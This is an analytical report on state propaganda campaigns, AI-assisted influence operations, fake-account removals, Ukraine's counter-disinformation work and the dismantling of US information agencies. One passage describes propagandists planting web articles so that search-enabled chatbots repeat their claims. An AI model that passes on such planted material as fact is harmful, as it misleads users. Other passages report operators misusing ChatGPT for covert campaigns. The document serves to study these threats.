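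AI companies have better evidence of what operators do because they can see what people ask their models for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without the model's help. The status reports also described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers.

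The operation had hundreds of staff, which is surprising given its access to AI. This suggests that software had taken over some of the writing but left people with plenty of other work, which is consistent with RAND's view that AI mostly multiplies what influence staff can already do. The refusal also supports Paul and Posard's decision to concentrate on distribution, because propagandists shut out of one company's model can turn to another's.

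The same OpenAI report describes a batch of AI-generated posts in which some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably one of the main reasons. Nobody assigned the posts to accounts at random, so some may have been better than others, but the result is consistent with the idea that gaining an audience is harder than producing text.

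OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more Chinese campaigns. In one, people who probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and make images about data centres raising household electricity bills. In the other, operators produced cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They specified in their prompts that the cartoons should include Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no visible engagement, and it placed the activity in the lowest category of a scale that ranks influence operations by how far they spread.

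One work report from the data centre campaign described repeated testing of topics, formats and audiences. This is a manual version of Paul and Posard's feedback loop, in which people read the results. The campaign also posted links to genuine news stories about electricity prices, so a fact-checker would have had little to correct.

OpenAI had a stake in the subject, since it depends on data centres and an associated group of accounts had spread false claims about its handling of user data. This makes its finding that the campaigns failed more convincing, because a dramatic success would have made a better story for the company. However, OpenAI can only report the operators it catches, and more careful ones may have done better.

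There is much stronger evidence that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 reached people. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, whom Jackson and Hendrix interviewed, followed 11 invented stories that portrayed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, as extravagant. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could track that story by counting posts on X that contained both words. On average, each story accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

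That is a large share, but people who post about a story may be mocking or refuting it. Linvill and Warren also chose well-documented stories, and unnoticed stories are less likely to be well documented, so the typical story may have done worse. They measured conversation and do not claim that anyone changed their mind. Linvill argues that conversation can still matter, because politicians may mistake what people discuss for what they believe. The campaign spread its stories through social media influencers, who already had an audience and introduced them to communities that were ready to believe them.

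Some operations can succeed without a wide audience. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure of Chinese operations that combine online manipulation with offline coercion. Such an operation succeeds if a dissident stops posting after months of threats, even if nobody else reads them. Flooding works in a similar way. Zhang's (2026) *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* reports that Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese government fills X's search results with pornography during political unrest to keep people from finding current information. Cheap production helps with flooding because the posts only have to crowd out other search results.

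Propagandists can also try to reach people through chatbots' answers. A chatbot that searches the web may find a planted article and repeat its claims in different words, away from the dubious website that published them. *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026) announced a discussion of propaganda in AI tools at FDD, an American think tank, and Axios has pointed readers to a study that found Russian disinformation flooding chatbots. Such studies typically count how often a chatbot repeats or cites propaganda in reply to researchers' questions. They don't measure how many ordinary users, who may ask quite different questions, see a planted claim or believe it.

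A member of the Vanderbilt team predicts in The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026) that China will spread its influence through AI that the rest of the world chooses to download. This forecast is so far less well supported than Paul and Posard's. But planting articles or releasing models would weaken their remedy, since neither requires a social media account.

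### What removals and sign-up limits have achieved

Removing fake accounts is the mildest way to follow the fifth suggestion from 2016, which was to turn down the flow of propaganda. X announced a large removal in August 2026. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reports that the company had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Zhang notes that X did not explain what the other accounts were doing.

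Twitter had found a Chinese network of about the same size in August 2019. It identified 936 core accounts and suspended some 200,000 more. In 2020 it disclosed another, with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 that amplified them. Operators have kept building new networks despite seven years of removals.

Removals may still have kept those networks small and obscure. Twitter said that it suspended the 200,000 accounts in 2019 before they became "substantially active", and an account removed early never gains a following. If a following is what propagandists find hardest to get, removals disrupt the part of their work that AI has done least to make easier. The operators in the data centre campaign seem to have struggled with removals, as their work reports dealt at length with keeping accounts from being removed. Low engagement is therefore a poor argument for leaving fake accounts alone,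 since removals may have helped cause it.

There is much less evidence on identity checks and fees. X has restricted sign-ups, but Bier said the flooding continued because the Chinese government had "a pool of 5–10 million accounts" registered before the restrictions. Any check that applies only to new accounts will have this weakness.

If platforms charged $1 per account, 200,000 accounts would cost $200,000, which a government that employs hundreds of people on such work could easily afford. Ten million accounts would cost $10 million, making flooding a more serious expense. A small fee would probably deter commercial spammers more than states, and for states the trail of payments might matter more than the price.

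Researchers need data to judge any of these measures, and platforms no longer share it as they once did. DiResta writes that Twitter used to give outside researchers the posts it had removed, so they could check who was behind a network and whether anyone had noticed it. The takedown X announced in August was its first public one in years. Without the posts, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 200 accounts influenced the argument about data centres.

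Better identity checks would also do little to stop the influencers Storm-1516 pays, because a real person who spreads a false story for money would pass the check and could afford the fee. Paul's 2023 suggestion to require labels on foreign propaganda suits this case better, provided investigators can show who paid the influencer.

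## Competing for audiences and organising governments: Ukraine and the United States

Checking and removing accounts can at best reduce how much propaganda people see. Paul and Matthews also advised governments to compete for audiences and to counter the effects of propaganda. No experiment can test advice on that scale, so the evidence has to come from governments that tried it. Ukraine spent eight years building the means to compete before it had to use them in a full-scale war. The United States, for which Paul wrote most of his advice, closed or cut back much of its capacity to compete in 2025.

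### Ukraine in 2014 and 2022

RAND's *Don't Sleep on Russian Information War Capabilities* (2022), by Paul and the RAND defence researcher Alyssa Demus, compares Ukraine's information campaigns in 2014 and 2022. It was written about five weeks into the full-scale invasion. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and moved into the Donbas, the Ukrainian government responded slowly and contradicted itself. Officials gave different casualty figures, and Russian propagandists used the discrepancies as proof of incompetence. By 2022 Kyiv was publishing quickly, in large volumes and on many platforms.

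Much of this output did not answer any Russian claim. Officials posted daily videos showing that the government was still at work, and Zelenskyy tailored his speeches to each foreign parliament. Other posts urged Russian soldiers to lay down their arms. This approach is close to what Paul and Matthews meant by countering effects, since Russia wanted Ukrainians to give up and foreign governments to stay out.

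Ukraine also had help from American intelligence. *Ukrainian Resistance to Russian Disinformation*, a later RAND report (Helmus and Holynska, 2024), describes how the US government announced on 14 January 2022 that Russia was planning to fake a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading. The government later added that the plan included a video with staged corpses and actors. This forewarned people about a specific lie, and Helmus and Holynska think that publishing the details probably spoiled the plan. Russia invaded anyway, so the warning could only affect how people judged the invasion. Few governments can learn so much about a lie in advance.

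Demus and Paul warned against concluding that Russia had lost the information war. State television, which 62% of Russians relied on for news, had spent eight years warning of Nazis in Ukraine. In a poll during the first days of the invasion, 58% of Russians approved of it. Misha Katsurin, a restaurant owner in Kyiv, wrote on Instagram that his father refused to accept that Russia was the aggressor, and hundreds of people replied with similar stories. Demus and Paul attributed this to early impressions that years of repetition had reinforced, and they expected messages aimed at much of the Russian public to fail.

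The poll may exaggerate support for the war, because Russians who opposed it had reason to hide their views from pollsters. But that doesn't explain why people didn't believe their own relatives. The stories are anecdotes, as Demus and Paul acknowledge, though they fit the evidence that long-held false beliefs are hard to correct.

Helmus and Holynska reached a similar conclusion about Russia two years later. They visited Kyiv in October 2023 and interviewed officials, military staff and civil society groups. They judged that Ukraine had largely succeeded in countering Russian disinformation at home, though it had more difficulty near the front line. It had won strong support abroad, which later weakened, and had mostly failed inside Russia.

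Their report discusses at length what Ukraine did before 2022. Fact-checking groups such as StopFake began work around the 2014 crisis, and foreign donors helped fund the sector. In 2021 the government founded the Center for Strategic Communications, which works with the civil society groups, and the Center for Countering Disinformation, which identifies and answers Russian stories.

Ukraine had also reduced the flow of propaganda. In 2017 it blocked the Russian social network VKontakte, then one of the country's most visited sites, and in 2021 Zelenskyy shut down three television channels linked to an ally of Putin. Users could get around the VKontakte ban with widely available software, but Helmus and Holynska cite research showing that Ukrainian activity on the network fell significantly. This is some of the best evidence that a restriction can work even when people can evade it. The ban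 didn't keep Russian propaganda out, though, and much of it now arrives through the messaging service Telegram, which reached 72% of Ukrainians in 2023.

Too much changed between 2014 and 2022 for anyone to say how much Ukraine's messaging mattered. In 2014 Russia denied that its troops were fighting in Ukraine, while in 2022 it invaded openly, so foreign audiences had less to be confused about. Ukraine also had a new president, new institutions, fewer Russian channels and better intelligence from its allies. An invasion may also unite a population regardless of what its government posts online.

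Helmus and Holynska acknowledge that they could not measure outcomes scientifically, and that many of the people they interviewed were judging their own work. Even the failure inside Russia is hard to interpret, because the Kremlin restricted foreign news and social media. Ukrainian messages may have failed to persuade Russians, or may never have reached them.

### Plans for an American information agency

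Demus and Paul blamed the weakness of American efforts partly on the lack of any national body to set a strategy and settle disputes between agencies. Paul and William Courtney, a former US ambassador to Kazakhstan and Georgia, had already proposed in RAND's *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve* (2016) that the State Department publish annual reports on foreign governments' propaganda, as it does on human rights, and name outlets such as RT and Sputnik. They also suggested that the department fund independent groups such as StopFake.

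Paul and Courtney wanted the department to give higher status to public diplomacy, meaning a government's communication with foreign publics. No career foreign affairs professional had ever held the department's top public diplomacy post. They also called for closer work with allied governments, because American warnings are more credible when other countries repeat them.

An annual report is too slow to counter a false story that spreads in a day, but it could be used to warn people in general terms about how propagandists work. Outside fact-checkers may reach people who distrust the government, but they would have to be truly independent, because their critics will soon find out who pays them.

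Paul and Courtney opposed the popular idea of reviving the US Information Agency (USIA), which ran much of American public diplomacy until 1999. Courtney had advised on merging USIA into the State Department, so he was defending a decision he had helped to make. Paul set out the case in more detail in July 2022 in *The Irony of Misinformation*, published in 19FortyFive and written with Matt Armstrong, a former governor of the board that oversaw US international broadcasting. They argue that USIA's admirers credit it with an influence it never had. It had no cabinet seat, Henry Kissinger shut it out of the National Security Council in 1969, and it was not responsible for countering foreign propaganda. They write that the best example of such work was the Active Measures Working Group, a small interagency team set up in 1981.

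Paul and Armstrong prefer the model of USIA's predecessor, the International Information Administration (IIA), which Secretary of State Dean Acheson created inside the State Department in 1952. It had half the department's staff and more than 40% of its budget. Its head reported directly to Acheson, and the IIA chaired a committee that included the CIA and the Defense Department, which helped the government match its words to its actions. It also counted personal contact as a form of information. For example, it sent an American expert on rural education to Turkey, and the Turkish government then sent 50 teachers to the United States for training.

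Paul and Armstrong offer two ways to rebuild something similar. The State Department could fix its bureaucratic problems and house the new organisation under a more powerful under secretary, or the government could create an independent cabinet-level agency with the same mission. Either version could take over scattered offices, including the Global Engagement Center (GEC), the State Department's office for countering foreign propaganda. Under this whole-of-government plan, one body would coordinate what many departments say and do, but not US-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America (VOA). Paul and Armstrong warn that these would lose credibility with their audiences if policymakers began to manage them.

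The history supports the plan less strongly than it first appears to. The IIA lasted little more than a year, and Paul and Armstrong give no measure of its effect on foreign audiences. It ended because the Eisenhower administration did not believe in its mission, and any successor could end for the same reason. By their count, the under secretary's post had been vacant more than 40 per cent of the time since its creation in 1999. They accept that a new organisation would need a supportive White House, but one that works only under a supportive president can't offer much continuity.

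Ukraine's experience also raises a doubt about centralisation. Helmus and Holynska credit a loosely coordinated network in which several groups watched for false stories and responded to them, sometimes duplicating each other's work. They warn that coordination can slow responses, and that American officials need too many approvals before they can say anything. A central agency could prevent mistakes like Kyiv's conflicting casualty figures, but if it had to approve every message, responses would usually come late. The agency would probably do better to agree on facts and aims and let others decide what to say.

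### Which defences suit a government

A report for the US military's European Command deals more directly with who should do what. Matthews, Demus and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Defending Against Russia’s Malign and Subversive Information Efforts in Europe*, follow propaganda from production through distribution to the people who consume it. Paul and Posard were among the co-authors. The report describes eight defences for the first two stages:

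| Stage | Defence | How it works | Main drawback | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Identity checks | Reduce the number of fake accounts | Put off new users | Long term |
| Production | Data protection laws | Make it harder to target people using their personal data | Also restrict legitimate advertisers | Long term |
| Production | Regulation of content | Regulators fine broadcasters or revoke licences | Can look like censorship | Immediate |
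| Production | Cyber operations | Governments disrupt the source | Risk escalation | Immediate |
| Distribution | Community moderation | Users police content, as on Wikipedia | Takes time to develop | Long term |
| Distribution | Flagging | Labels tell readers that content is false | May draw attention to it or entrench beliefs | Immediate |
| Distribution | Friction | Platforms make content slower to load or harder to find | Supports claims that elites control information | Immediate |
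| Distribution | Flooding | Other material competes for readers' attention | Becomes censorship if taken to extremes | Immediate |

Friction works because people are impatient. Matthews and colleagues cite research in which websites risked losing visitors once a page took four seconds or more to load. Flooding can be mild, as when Facebook shows related articles from trusted sources beside a doubtful one. At the other extreme, researchers estimate that the Chinese government posts 448 million comments a year to distract its own citizens.

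The quick measures are risky for a government, because people may see them as undemocratic and trust the government less. When Ukraine banned Dozhd, an independent Russian television channel, Human Rights Watch accused it of copying the Kremlin, and Russia gained an example of Ukrainian censorship. Matthews and colleagues therefore suggest that companies and civil society groups take the lead on flagging, friction and flooding. For the long-term measures, they consider a large government bureaucracy a poor match for decentralised propagandists, and recommend a whole-of-society approach in which local governments, industry and voluntary groups work together with government support.

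The report acknowledges that its researchers found few direct tests of these defences, and little work on why one might succeed where another fails. The table lists plausible options but gives no reason to prefer friction to flagging. The report also doesn't explain what happens if the companies don't want to do this work, a question that became more pressing after the American government withdrew from much of it.

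### American closures since 2024

The GEC lost its legal mandate in December 2024, when Congress did not renew it, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. The State Department set up a different office in its place. *The Downfall of the Global Engagement Center and Disappearing Guardrails Against Disinformation* (Scherling, 2025) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office on 16 April 2025. The Foreign Malign Influence Center brought together intelligence about foreign interference. *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz*, which a UK parliamentary committee received in December 2025, also lists it among the American defences that the Trump administration and members of Congress had dismantled.

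A year after the closure, Rubio gave some of the work to embassies. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, describes a cable that told diplomats to counter hostile messages, expose what adversaries were doing and recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders. It also told them to coordinate with the military's psychological operations unit, and suggested using AI tools and Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. Uren points out that Community Notes checks individual claims and does not expose the campaign behind them. A coordinated group can also block a note by making opinion on it look divided.

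The cable follows part of the advice to compete, and Helmus and Holynska also recommended working with local influencers. But Uren, drawing on a report in The Guardian, describes the approach as a way to make American-funded messages seem local. If the influencers hide who pays them, they are using the kind of disguise that Paul and Matthews wanted governments to expose when Russia used it. An audience that found out would have good reason to distrust later messages too.

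Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026) reports that the State Department still does some analysis of foreign propaganda, and that it explained its decentralised strategy after a request from Congress. Ukraine's response was also decentralised, but it had two government centres and many experienced groups monitoring Russian propaganda. Without such monitoring, a diplomat who notices a false story in one country may have no way of knowing that the same network is spreading it in ten others.

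The government also cut the broadcasters that compete for foreign audiences. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the US Agency for Global Media, which runs VOA and funds other networks, to shrink to the minimum required by law. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025, updated to October 2026) records that VOA was then broadcasting in eight languages, none of them English, compared with 49 before the order. The Arabic television channel Alhurra stopped broadcasting in April 2025. Radio Free Asia said in February 2026 that it had resumed its Mandarin, Tibetan and Uyghur services.

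The administration asked for $153 million to close the agency in an orderly way. Congress did not agree to the closure and provided $652.7 million, about three-quarters of the previous year's budget. VOA still offered 84% fewer languages than before. According to July figures, the agency was paying an estimated $1.6 million a week to keep 420 employees on leave.

The State Department's inspector general found in September 2026 that the cuts had reduced the agency's ability to carry out its core mission. The *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* on the #SaveVOA campaign site reports that the inspector general also criticised the agency for making most of the changes in a single day, without showing that it had properly considered their costs and benefits. These findings don't show what VOA's former listeners turned to, or whether they now believe more Russian or Chinese propaganda.

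The courts have ruled against much of this. In March 2026 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, found that Kari Lake had served unlawfully as the agency's acting chief executive and overturned the reductions. An appeals court then suspended his order for employees to return to work. On 10 November the appeals court ruled unanimously that officials could not remove VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, without an advisory board's approval. Hoyt (2026), in *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute*, notes that Trump had dismissed six of the board's seven members. The ruling does not restore the missing language services.

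Editorial independence has suffered as well. State Media Monitor cites an NPR report that the executive in charge of VOA's Persian service urged editors not to book guests who might criticise Trump. Paul and Armstrong feared that this kind of interference would destroy the broadcasters' credibility. Iranians already have state media that avoid criticising their own leaders, so they would have little reason to switch to an American service with similar habits.

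### The free-speech dispute

Rubio said the State Department office had worked to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". The GEC's task was to track foreign operations, but FOX 29's *State Department shuts down disinformation office targeting Russia, China, Iran* reports that the GEC occasionally named domestic websites and accounts it believed were amplifying propaganda on subjects such as the war in Ukraine.

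This concern is reasonable because a government can discourage speech without banning it. If a federal office links an American website to Russian propaganda, platforms may hide the site's posts and advertisers may leave. The owner could lose readers and income without a hearing, even if they simply hold an opinion that Russia also finds useful.

Defenders of the GEC deny that it censored anyone. In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025), senators called the claim that the GEC had tried to censor conservatives a "baseless conspiracy theory". The State Department later released documents that it presented as proof of a vast censorship scheme. DiResta (2026), in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, concludes that they show no such scheme. She is not neutral, since critics have made similar accusations against her former colleagues at the Stanford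 Internet Observatory.

One of those accusations, Jankowicz writes, was that the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that involved the observatory, had censored 22 million tweets about the 2020 election. In fact the researchers had tracked that many and identified 2,890 that they thought broke Twitter's rules. Twitter took no action on nearly two-thirds of those 2,890.

The figures show that the claim was false by a very wide margin. But Twitter did act on roughly a thousand posts, and the project was separate from the GEC, so the figures don't show whether the GEC was right to name American websites. Jankowicz also has a personal stake, because in 2022 she led a short-lived disinformation board at the Department of Homeland Security. Opponents called it a "Ministry of Truth" within hours of its launch, although it had no budget or operational powers.

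Her evidence also shows why foreign and domestic speech are hard to separate. American prosecutors alleged in 2024 that RT had sent $10 million through Tenet Media, a company that paid conservative YouTube influencers for the kind of videos they were already making. Investigators who trace Russian money will sometimes find that it went to Americans with sincere opinions. They can expose the payment without judging the opinions, and viewers can then decide how much the payment matters.

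The free-speech argument doesn't justify the cuts to broadcasting, since it was never VOA's job to police what Americans say. Officials defended the cuts by objecting to the networks' content, according to *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026). Four VOA journalists are now suing the agency, alleging that managers suppressed coverage and made them publish White House talking points. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case.

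Congress could answer much of the objection to the GEC by creating a narrower successor, one that could investigate foreign governments, their outlets and the people they pay, but could not rate American publications or ask platforms to remove Americans' posts. These limits would allow Paul and Courtney's annual report on foreign propaganda, but would prevent the agency from naming an American website only because it agreed with Russia.
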